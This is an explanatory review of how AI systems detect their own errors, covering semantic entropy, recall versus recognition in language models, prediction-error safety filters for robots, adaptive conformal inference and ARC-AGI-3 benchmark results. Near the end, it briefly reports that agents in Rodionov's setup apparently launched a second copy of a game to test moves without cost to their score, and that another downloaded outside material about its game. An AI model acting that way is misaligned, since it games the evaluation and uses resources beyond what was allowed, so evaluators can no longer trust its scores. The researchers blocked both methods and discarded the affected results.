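Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question repeatedly. It can do worse than guessing at detecting errors the model repeats every time, because right answers sometimes vary more than these errors do. Asking the model directly worked better on these errors, so a model can have some information about an error that isn't apparent from its repeated answers.

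Repeated errors also seem harder to remove by making models larger. In two model families with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If this trend continues, comparing answers will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

One possible remedy is to train the model to vary its answers more when it is uncertain. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) proposes this after finding that a small Llama model gave identical answers in ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations. But the training can only bring out uncertainty the model already has, so more varied wording won't help if the model has firmly learned a wrong date.

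Another remedy is to consult a second model. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, the much larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues improved detection by adding the second model's internal activations to those of the first. The review is then no longer intrinsic, because it relies on knowledge from the second model's training.

### Recognising a fact without recalling it

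People can often pick a name from a list when they can't recall it unaided, and language models show a similar gap. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to judge whether a proposed cure was right before they could name the cure themselves. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to name the cure also declined faster than their ability to recognise it.

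The same gap appeared in GPT-5.4 when the researchers asked about basketball scores from around 2013. It gave the correct score for half of the games. When they proposed a score instead, it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. So if two people disagree about a score and one is right, the model would accept only the right score about 70% of the time and only the wrong one about 2% of the time.

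So a question about a date can also be easier to check than to answer, if the model has only partly learned the fact. But in this test the researchers supplied the correct score, whereas in a self-review the model has to produce it. Rejecting a wrong score doesn't show which of the many others is right. The model may also be more likely to accept its own wrong score than one the researchers made up. Longer reasoning barely changed how often the models recalled a score or judged one correctly overall, but it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both right and wrong scores.

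Davidson and colleagues also changed some of the invented facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models then gave the new answer when asked for it, but when asked whether each answer was correct, they said yes to both the old and the new. The training sentences stated the new facts many times, but none stated that the old ones were no longer true.

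## Comparing predictions with what happens

A driving model can detect that a road is icy by braking hard for half a second, but not by recalculating the braking distance. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h and the model predicts that it will slow to 38 km/h in that time. On black ice, the car is still doing 48 km/h. The 10 km/h difference between the predicted and observed speeds is the prediction error. To obtain it, the model has to predict, act, observe and compare.

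Prediction error differs between an icy road and a dry road that look exactly alike, because the ice affected how the car slowed down. Unfamiliarity, ensemble disagreement and stated confidence are the same for both roads.

New observations can also correct a model's predictions. In the work by Berger and colleagues, imagined episodes drifted towards familiar states. When the models instead received a new camera image at every step, the gap between predicted and actual body positions shrank after an unfamiliar start, and the reward predictions were accurate.

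### Retraining after a surprise

Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, use prediction errors to decide when a robot should start learning again. Their system is built on DreamerV3, a version of the Dreamer agent. While the robot works, its world model keeps predicting the next 15 steps. Once those steps have passed, the system computes the average error for each measured quantity x, such as speed:

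e(x, t) = (1/15) · sum over i = 1 to 15 of |x̂(t + i) − x(t + i)|,

where x̂ is the predicted value. Averaging over all quantities gives the observation error, and the same formula applied to the reward gives the reward error. The system tracks both because reward errors can be sparse or late, while observation errors don't show whether a change affects the task.

If either error moves more than three standard deviations from its recent mean, the system treats this as a change in the world and retrains both the world model and the policy that chooses actions. It uses only data from after the change, since older data may reflect dynamics that no longer hold. Retraining ends when the errors, the reward and several internal training measures have stabilized.

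| Robot | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-legged walker | Gear ratio of one joint halved | Walked again within 10,000 steps (2 minutes), for slightly less reward |
| Simulated four-legged robot | Motors of one hind leg cut to a third of their speed | Walked steadily after about 5,000 steps (4 minutes) |
| Model car, 1:10 scale | Moved from the simulator to a real track | Drove steadily after about 10,000 steps (8 minutes) and regained its simulator reward after about 40,000 |
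| The same car | Socks on the rear wheels | Lost about 20% of its reward, then learned to drive more slowly |

The walker's results are averages over ten runs, and the four-legged robot's are averages over nine. In another run with the four-legged robot, the measures never settled and the system stopped.

The test with socks is the closest of these to black ice, but the observation error barely changed in it. The error in the car's rate of turning peaked clearly, but averaging it with the other errors probably hid the peak. If a system tracks 20 quantities, each with a usual error of 0.1, and one error grows tenfold, the average rises only from 0.1 to 0.145. Giving each quantity its own alarm would avoid this but cause more false alarms. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, about 5% of steps would set off at least one of 20 such alarms by chance.

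### A car in a slippery zone

Retraining takes minutes, which is too long for a car that is already sliding. Cao and Bansal use the prediction error to make a robot more cautious immediately, without changing its world model.

The method is a safety filter, which checks each action a robot's controller proposes and replaces any that look dangerous. The filter relies on a safety value V(z), the smallest safety margin the robot would reach from latent state z if it did everything possible to stay safe. A negative value means failure is unavoidable. Because the filter learns these values from episodes imagined by the world model, a wrong model can make a dangerous state look safe.

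At each step, the filter does the following:

1. The world model predicts the next latent state, ẑ.
2. After the action, an encoder estimates the actual latent state, z, from the new observation.
3. The filter computes the error e = ‖z − ẑ‖, the distance between the two.
4. Past errors determine a radius around the next prediction. The filter searches within that radius for the state with the lowest safety value, and a safety policy takes over if this value is too low.

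When predictions are accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely interferes.

Cao and Bansal compared it with a controller that had no filter and with three other filters. LatentSafe doesn't adapt. UNISafe, from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, treats latent states as unsafe if an ensemble disagrees about them. ACoFi, from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), checks whether successive safety values are consistent. If an action's safety value was higher than the next state justifies, ACoFi requires a larger margin.

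One study trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simple simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training.

| Filter | Signal | What happened in the slippery zone |
|---|---|---|
| LatentSafe | None | The car hit the obstacle |
| UNISafe | Ensemble disagreement | The signal stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit the obstacle |
| ACoFi | Inconsistent safety values | The signal stayed at zero for several steps, and the car hit the obstacle |
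| Cao and Bansal's | Latent prediction error | The signal rose sharply when the car entered the zone, and the car steered clear |

ACoFi's signal stayed at zero because the safety values implied that the car was getting safer. The filter had learned those values from the same wrong world model, so they could be consistent with one another and still be wrong. The table describes a single illustrative drive, but Cao and Bansal also mapped the ensemble's disagreement over many positions and headings. The disagreement was low everywhere, with no noticeable difference between the inside and outside of the zone.

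### A vase and a tomato

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Each run ended in success, failure (a safety violation) or incompletion. When the world model made only its ordinary errors, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and succeeded about as often as the others.

They then created larger errors by changing the world model's time step from 0.1 seconds to 0.05 or 0.2, or by giving it observations up to four steps old. Their filter now had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi. UNISafe had the fewest failures but left many runs incomplete. Its ensemble's predictions often disagreed in this more complex task, so the safety policy kept taking over and the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more runs incomplete than before, partly because the ordinary controller had never learned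 to resume the task after an intervention.

A real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 successful and 20 failed throws under each of three conditions with each of the four filters, 480 runs in all. They counted how many failures each filter prevented and how many successes it preserved. Under familiar conditions, all four prevented many failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few failures, while UNISafe and Cao and Bansal's filter still prevented many. When observations were ten steps old (about 0.7 seconds), Cao and Bansal's filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the others.

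UNISafe's success with the jerked throws shows that ensemble disagreement can be useful when the action is unusual. Old observations are different because each image looks ordinary and only its timing is wrong. Testing with old observations also favours the new filter, because they create the mismatch between prediction and observation that it measures. Because the arm was replaying recorded movements, UNISafe could not stall as it had in the simulation.

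### How large the safety margin should be

The radius in Cao and Bansal's filter comes from a method that Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed for data whose distribution changes over time. Ordinary conformal prediction chooses a margin from past errors and a fixed miss rate α. The adaptive version replaces the fixed rate with a working rate α_t, which it updates after every outcome:

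α_{t+1} = α_t + γ · (α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is the step size. A lower working rate produces a wider range.

With a target miss rate of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, the working rate starts at 0.1. A miss lowers it by 0.05 · 0.9 = 0.045, to 0.055, and a second miss lowers it to 0.01. A third would lower it to −0.035. When the rate is below zero, the range includes every possible value and cannot miss, so the rate rises by 0.005 per step and the range becomes finite again after seven steps. Since nine hits cancel one miss, the working rate stays level in the long run only if about 10% of the ranges miss.

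Gibbs and Candès prove that after T steps

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γ · T),

where α₁ is the starting rate. For the numbers above, the bound is 0.95 / (0.05 · T) = 19/T. It is vacuous for the first 19 steps, when it allows a deviation of 1 or more, but after 1,000 steps it is 0.019, so the share of misses must be between 8.1% and 11.9%. The proof needs no assumption about the data, because the working rate can never fall below −γ or rise above 1 + γ. The sum of all its changes is therefore limited, and so is the number of surplus misses.

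Gibbs and Candès used stock prices to test predicted ranges for daily volatility that were meant to be right 90% of the time. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, ranges with a fixed miss rate failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ranges stayed right about 90% of the time. A larger step size makes the ranges adapt faster but also fluctuate more.

The guarantee is weaker than the ordinary one because it holds only on average over the stream of data, as *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes. Like the ordinary guarantee, it can hold even if the range misses the actual outcome on every icy road.

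An infinite range is also of little use to a robot, because the search would then include latent states that match no physical situation. Cao and Bansal therefore cap the radius, using errors from a separate set of calibration runs. But the original proof depends on infinite ranges, so the capped version must also assume that new runs are statistically interchangeable with the calibration runs. Under this assumption, and with their settings for the simulated arm, there is at least a 95% probability that the error exceeds the radius in no more than a fraction 0.3 + 17/T of steps. A slippery zone absent from the calibration runs would violate the assumption, and the filter's own interventions can violate it too. The theorem also limits only how often the error exceeds the radius, so it doesn't guarantee that the robot is safe.

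### The error comes after the action

Domberg and Schildbach measure prediction error over 15 steps, which takes 0.75 seconds on their model car. In that time, a full-size car at 50 km/h travels 10 m. Cao and Bansal's filter can respond after one step, but they too describe their method as reactive. Retraining is slower still, and Domberg and Schildbach acknowledge that a robot has to repeat a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it.

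A driver can gain time by testing the brakes well before an obstacle, but a gentle test may not reveal black ice. If the driver asks for only half the braking that the ice allows, the car slows exactly as it would on dry asphalt, so the prediction is correct on both roads. An error appears only when the driver brakes harder than the ice allows.

Another approach is to prepare for errors before they happen. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) adds disturbances to the world model's predicted mean and spread, then looks for actions that remain safe under the worst of them. One set of tests used a simulated car with known disturbances, so the researchers could calculate the right action for comparison. It is difficult to decide how large a disturbance to allow. If it is large enough to cover black ice, the car has to assume that it might need 98 m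 to stop, even on a dry road.

### Only visited situations are tested

A model's prediction errors on dry roads don't show how well it predicts braking on ice. A system has to enter an unfamiliar situation to find its prediction errors there. Hansen and Wang used their world model's internal warning signals to choose which situations to enter. Their system predicted the outcomes of several possible action sequences, carried out the one with the strongest warning and recorded what happened. They collected 50 such episodes for each of ten new simulated tasks, then retrained the model on these episodes and data from ten familiar tasks.

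On a scale from 0 to 1, planning with the retrained model scored 0.325 on the new tasks, up from 0.276 without retraining. Data from expert controllers or human players brought the score to 0.362, while data from random actions lowered it to 0.228. So retraining on real outcomes helps only when they come from situations that matter for the task.

A crash in a simulator does no damage, so a simulated car can seek out situations where its predictions are worst more freely than a real car could. These warning signals also would not lead a real car to ice that looks like dry asphalt.

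### Random noise is surprising too

A large prediction error can also come from chance. The standard example is the noisy TV. An agent rewarded for visiting places where its predictions fail may stay in front of a screen of white noise forever, because it can never learn to predict the next image. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) adds that an agent with a remote control could switch on such a TV itself.

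Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the prediction error in 1991, and in the same year also proposed rewarding its improvement. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, show that both are approximations of a single formula:

reward = current error − error that would remain after training.

Rewarding the raw error amounts to assuming that training could remove all of it. Rewarding improvement amounts to using the error after one more training step as a noisy estimate of the error that training can't remove. Bhaskara and Wang instead train a second network, the critic, to predict this remaining error, and subtract it from the current error to get the reward. If the TV and an unexplored room both produce an error of 5, but training could reduce only the room's error, to 0, the TV earns 0 and the room earns 5. In a small grid world that mixed predictable and random events, this method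 produced a more accurate world model than rewarding raw errors or visits to rarely seen places.

The same subtraction could make an alarm more precise, because an error of 2 m might be normal on gravel and alarming on asphalt. But the remaining error also includes mistakes the model's design prevents it from correcting, such as those of a model limited to straight lines, and the critic would learn to treat them as noise.

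Faulty sensors also cause surprise. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer (2026) uses the world model to reject sensor readings that are too surprising, which preserved the performance of agents in driving simulators when their sensors were noisy. In the 2025 version of the paper, surprise grew in proportion to the strength of the noise. Rejecting surprising readings assumes that the model is right and the sensor is wrong. On black ice, the surprising speed readings are correct, so rejecting them would remove the evidence that the prediction had failed.

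### The encoder can hide the error

Many systems compare a prediction with an encoder's description of the world, which can also be wrong. Hansen and Wang's encoder and decoder redrew an unseen maze with familiar walls, so a prediction based on the wrong walls could match the next encoded image. In Cao and Bansal's filter, the encoder also receives the predicted state, so its estimate of what happened partly depends on the prediction.

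An encoder trained on more varied images can help. On new tasks, Hansen and Wang's encoder and decoder reproduced images with a quality of 17 dB, while a ready-made pair trained on far more data reached 37 dB. (An increase of 10 dB means a tenfold smaller squared error.) After retraining on the new tasks, Hansen and Wang's pair reached 38 dB.

A variable can also be missing from the latent state. *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* (2025) reports that safety filters become short-sighted when the latent state lacks what they need to judge safety. The remedy is to train the world model with extra sensors, so that it learns to infer the missing variable from the sensors it will have after training. The researchers tested this on a real robot arm that had to keep wax from overheating. The method can work only if the ordinary sensors pick up some trace of the variable.

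Latent prediction error may track the wrong things even when no variable is missing. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested a video model on simulated clips of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. The ball stopped at the height of the platform in half of the clips and kept falling in the other half. Physically, it can only stop at the platform and fall through the gap. But in both settings, the model's average error was higher when the ball stopped, so a ball that passed through the solid platform caused less "surprise" than one that landed on it.

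A fixed alarm threshold wrongly flagged about 69% of the physically possible clips, including every clip of a ball landing normally. In other videos, repeating a single frame raised a related model's error, while shifting the colours of the whole clip lowered it. Hristov and colleagues also tested three models that take actions as input, and the models' errors rose when the stated action was wrong. Latent error therefore carries some information about what happened, but a threshold that works in one setting may fail in another. Cao and Bansal's adaptive radius avoids a fixed threshold but still depends on the encoder.

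Domberg and Schildbach avoid this dependence by comparing predictions directly with measurements. For a car braking on ice, an accelerometer would reveal the error even if the encoder had represented the road as dry.

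## Feedback without a body

The software around a language model can run programs the model writes, fetch documents or carry out the model's moves in a game, and return the results to it. Those results can contain information the model couldn't get by reviewing its own answer. How much they reveal about an error depends on where they come from.

### Six sources of feedback

| Feedback | What it can confirm | What it leaves open |
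|---|---|---|
| Program run | The program gives the expected output for this input | Other inputs, and whether the expected output is right |
| Proof checker | The program meets its specification for every input covered | Whether the specification fits the world |
| Document | A source agrees with the answer | Whether the source is correct, current and about the same case |
| Simulator | The result follows from the simulator's rules | Whether the world has the same rules |
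| Human label | A person judged the answer right | Whether that person had the information to judge it |
| Record of past interactions | The model's rules reproduce what happened before | Anything the record doesn't contain |

If a model writes a program for braking distances and leaves out the unit conversion, a test that expects 14 m from 50 km/h on dry asphalt fails, then passes once the model adds the conversion. The test would also pass if the real road were icy, because whoever wrote the test supplied both the friction coefficient of 0.7 and the expected answer. It also covers only one input, so it wouldn't reveal that the program divides by zero when the coefficient is 0.

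A proof can cover every input. The programmer states in formal logic what the program must do, and a proof checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after patching bugs it had found. Such work used to take experts years; verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

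One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. No realistic number of test runs could establish that. But a program without memory errors can still give wrong results.

A specification can also be too weak. If it requires only that a sorting program's output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. Even a good specification contains assumptions about the world. For the car, a proof might show that the program always brakes early enough if the friction coefficient is at least 0.7. On black ice the coefficient is lower, so the theorem is still true but no longer applies. The proof checker cannot detect this because friction enters the proof only as an assumption.

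Documents can supply the missing fact. A morning report of ice on the bridge would correct the prediction of 14 m, unless the report was out of date by noon or was about another bridge. But if the model learned a false claim from a web page in training, reading the same page again provides no further evidence for the claim.

A simulator lets a model try emergency braking a thousand times without damage, but its developers set the road's friction. If they set it to 0.7, every simulated stop confirms a stopping distance of 14 m, even if the real road is more slippery. Human labels have a similar weakness. A person labeling the camera image will probably repeat the model's mistake because the road looks dry, but someone who has just slipped on that road can correct it.

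The last source of feedback is the system's own log of its actions and their outcomes. The system can test a new theory against the whole log without taking another action. But it can't use a log of stops on dry roads to test a theory about stopping on ice.

### Games with no stated rules

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, tests how well a system can learn from its own actions when nobody has told it the rules. It has 135 games: 25 are public, 55 are "semi-private" games for testing commercial models, and 55 are fully private games for a competition (*ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation, 2026).

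Each game shows a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, though not every game offers all of these. There are no instructions, letters, numbers or familiar symbols, so the player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. After every action, the game shows the new grid and waits for the next action. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

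Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that every person can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

The score for a level depends on the number of actions:

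S = min(1.15, h/a)²,

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among the people who completed the level. A system that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1% for that level, and one that needs twice the baseline gets 25%. An unfinished level gets zero, and the official test stops a model that has used five times the baseline.

Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15. A system that completes only the first three levels, using twice the baseline number of actions on each, scores (1 + 2 + 3) · 25% / 15 = 10%. A game's score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so efficiency on early levels does not make up for unfinished ones.

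This scoring counts an action that only tests a theory the same as one that makes progress, but it doesn't count reasoning or imagined moves. A good world model therefore improves the score by replacing real actions with predicted ones.

### From below 1% to 100%

In March, the four models on the official leaderboard scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. A system that completed only the first level of every five-level game at human efficiency would have scored 6.7%, so these models rarely completed the first level efficiently. By November, the best score was 100%. The table gives results for the semi-private games.

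| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Reasoning state kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The dates and most of the higher figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the standard-harness scores of the last three models, taken from the results the foundation released on December 4. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 presumably belongs in the last column, since its standard score is 81.2%.

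A harness is the software that passes observations to a model, stores its memory and carries out its actions. The standard harness keeps only the notes that the model saves. The alternative, which the foundation calls a provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations.

OpenAI had pointed out the difference in July, after examining some of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Each picture has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most 42 pictures, while some levels take people hundreds of actions. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting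 it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison favors GPT-5.6 Sol because its score comes from the public games, which are easier.

The effect of memory is clearer in GPT-6 Astra's results. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's score in the standard harness rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it scored at least 98.4% at every effort level from medium up. More reasoning before each move seems to have partly made up for the information the standard harness discarded. With one harness or the other, the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down the rules of a game as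 logical statements and invented a shorthand for keeping track of the situation.

Both harnesses returned the same kind of feedback after every action, so the difference comes from how the model could use it. To learn from a failed prediction, a system has to know what it predicted and why. If it has kept only a record of its actions, it can see that a block didn't move, but not that this contradicts the theory behind its last ten actions.

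Researchers disagree about how much of the 100% to credit to the model. The foundation argued in *ARC-AGI-3* that official scores should not depend on a harness made for the games. On a variant of one public game, a harness designed by researchers raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. This is a good reason to distrust harnesses that contain strategies for particular games, but a weaker reason to distrust the adapter, which only preserves what the model has worked out for itself.

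Training on similar games is a more serious worry. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model improved much less on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. It stated the hidden rules of a Witness puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but scored below its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. This pattern would fit training on similar games, though it doesn't show what data Anthropic used.

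The foundation tried to limit this problem by giving the private games different mechanics from the public ones. Its competition on the fully private games also gives some independent evidence. Faisal reports that the team Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline, so learning these games from feedback no longer requires the largest commercial models.

### A level won on a wrong theory

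Earlier models received exact feedback and still drew wrong conclusions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 runs by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The analysts wrote a correct strategy for each game, used coding agents to compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 did not normally return its reasoning, so they ran it in a special mode that prompted it for more explicit descriptions.

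The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. It never combined the two to solve the game, which required rotating the container correctly and then dipping it to reproduce a target pattern.

In other runs, the models mistook a game for one they knew from training, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks, and wasted actions testing moves that made sense only in Breakout. Each new picture of the game gave the models a chance to discover the mistake.

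The third failure came after Claude Opus 4.7 had completed the first level of the game ka59 in 37 actions, on the wrong theory that a click teleported the active character. The first level could be completed despite this error, but the second required the player to match shapes and push them. By then the model had settled on the rule "click each target to fill it". It never recovered and scored 2.04% on the game.

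Winning a level is real external feedback, but it showed only that the whole sequence of actions reached the goal, not which of the model's beliefs had contributed. Predicting the picture after each click would have been a stricter test, if the wrong theory and the right one implied different pictures somewhere in that level.

Forming a correct theory didn't prevent failure either. In another game, the same model recognised at its fourth step that movements were mirrored, and completed the first level. In the second, it discovered after 227 steps that the mirror's axis could move, but then switched to invented rules about punching holes. ARC Prize also found that Claude Opus 4.7 tended to settle on one theory too early, while GPT-5.5 more often mentioned the right idea but kept reconsidering it and didn't turn it into a plan. The models' scores don't show this difference.

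Models have since solved nearly all of the semi-private games, so these failures do not reflect fixed limits of language models. They are still good examples of how a system can misread accurate feedback.

### Rules written as a program

One remedy is to make the theory explicit enough for a computer to test. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, had a coding agent write the rules of each game as a Python program. The procedure works as follows:

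1. The agent takes some actions, and the software records every action and picture.
2. The agent writes a program that predicts the next picture from the current state and the action.
3. A verifier replays all the recorded actions in the program and compares its pictures with the real ones, cell by cell. Any difference is an error to fix.
4. The agent simplifies the program by replacing special cases with general rules.
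5. It searches for a winning plan inside the program.
6. It carries out the plan in the real game one action at a time, and stops as soon as a real picture differs from the predicted one.

The agent uses old feedback in the third step and new feedback in the sixth. Replaying the record requires no actions in the game, so the agent can test each revision of its rules against everything that has happened so far. This matters because, as Rodionov points out, checking a program or formal proof takes few resources, but in an unfamiliar environment each trial can take time, lower the score or change the situation irreversibly.

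With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58%. With GPT-5.4, it completed eight and scored 41%.

Many different programs can reproduce the same record exactly. Suppose pressing a key has moved a block one cell to the right in all eight attempts, and no red cell has been in the way. One program always moves the block right, and another does so unless the next cell is red. The simpler program is the better guess, but a later level may well include red cells that stop the block. To decide between the two, the agent has to push the block towards a red cell, where their predictions differ. The Model Discovery Agent, which ARC Prize describes, similarly proposes several causal explanations of the data and uses them to decide what to test next.

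A record can also mislead an agent about things that change. ARC Prize describes a competition entry that remembers which types of object have not reacted to clicks and ignores them for the rest of the level. This saves actions, but the agent will overlook a door that opens only after the player has found the key.

In the July study, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?*, Rodionov (2026) tried to find out which parts of the procedure help. Four versions of the agent played the public games. The first kept a description of the rules in words. The second also had to maintain a program, the third received repeated prompts to simplify it, and the fourth added replay checking along with ready-made templates. All four could write and run code at any time. The table gives their scores.

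| Model and reasoning effort | Words | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

The version with replay checking came first in every row, but its lead over the runner-up ranged from less than one point to 7. Each version played each game only once per setting, and scores on single games vary a lot, so the smallest leads could be due to chance. In the second row, the scores are almost the same, but the version with replay checking left fewer levels unsolved than the version without it (45 versus 59) and used far more computation.

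Writing a program did not help by itself. In both GPT-5.5 settings, the agent did better with a description in words than with a program it was not required to replay. A program makes a theory precise, but the theory can still be wrong, and the program takes effort to maintain. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the replay check, because the fourth version also received templates and other tools.

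Rodionov then tried the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. With replay checking, it completed every level of the public games at the two highest effort settings, using less than half as many actions as the human baseline. At maximum effort, the version that kept its rules in words also completed every level, with 41% fewer actions than the baseline. A sufficiently capable model can apparently check its theory against the record without a prescribed procedure. But GPT-5.6 Sol was released after the public games, and Rodionov did not test it on private ones.

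The same model scored only 13.3% on these games in the official harness. Both of Rodionov's versions gave it persistent files, the ability to run code and a continuing conversation. Those resources mattered much more for this model than the formal replay check did.

A complete record of what a model has seen and done can be useful even without a program that encodes the rules. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won the foundation's 2026 paper prize for an approach that stores this record and lets the model search it with code.

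Agents can also find feedback that nobody meant to provide. In an early version of Rodionov's setup, one agent appears to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves without affecting its score. Such a copy would be a perfect simulator, which a driver on an unfamiliar road doesn't have. Another agent appears to have downloaded outside material about its game. Rodionov blocked both methods and discarded the affected results.

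### Exploring first and answering later

ARC-AGI-3 measures whether a system can win efficiently. To do so, the system needs accurate rules for the situations on its path, but it may have learned little about other situations, like the taxi models that gave valid directions until they were forced to take a detour. WorldTest separates learning about an environment from succeeding in it.

Warrier and colleagues introduced this test in October 2025 in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning*. A system first explores a small grid world with no goal and no reward. It then faces one of three kinds of task in a different version of that world: filling in hidden parts of a sequence of pictures, planning a route to a goal, or detecting that a rule has changed. The last is closest to the problem of black ice, because the system has to notice that what it learned no longer holds.

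The researchers compared 517 people with five language models on 129 tasks in 43 grid worlds, and the people did better. Giving the models more computation improved their results in only some worlds, so a shortage of reasoning was probably not the only problem. A system that has chosen uninformative experiments cannot recover the missing observations by thinking longer.

This comparison is older than any of the high scores on ARC-AGI-3, so we can infer little from it about the models of late 2026. Given the rise from below 1% to 100%, current models would probably explore and plan better. The rise is weaker evidence about detecting changed rules, because the ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't reward a system for knowing rules it doesn't need to win.

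### Slow, noisy and costly feedback

Several properties of the games make feedback unusually easy to use. The next picture arrives at once and is exact, so one wrongly predicted cell is enough to refute a theory. A mistake wastes a few actions, and a player who loses can restart the level. The game also does not advance until the player acts, and in Rodionov's July study the median run took nearly four and a half hours. By contrast, a driver travelling at 50 km/h has less than three seconds before reaching an obstacle 40 m away.

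However, the feedback in these games is far from complete. The system sees what changed on the screen, but not why, and nobody tells it the goal. Models that do well have had to choose experiments, explain the results and revise their explanations. Those abilities would be useful wherever a system learns by trying things out.

Replay checks may transfer poorly if the feedback is noisy. Real braking distances vary slightly between stops, so a check that required an exact match would reject every model of a road. Allowing a margin of half a metre solves that problem but also lets slightly wrong models pass, and their errors can add up over a planner's long chain of predictions.

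Noise also increases the number of experiments needed, whereas in a game without randomness one action might be enough. Suppose a new way of training a neural network raises its accuracy by half a point, and accuracy varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. The difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard error of √(2/n) points. For half a point to equal two standard errors, an experimenter needs 32 runs of each method, or 64 in all.

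Experimenters are strongly tempted to stop earlier when each run uses much of the budget, and doing so can exaggerate results even if every measurement is correct. If an experimenter tries 20 useless methods once each, the best will appear to improve accuracy by almost 1.9 points on average, purely by chance. A second run would usually expose the mistake, but it would use more of the budget.

AI research has feedback of this kind. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the human method, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain, respectively. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

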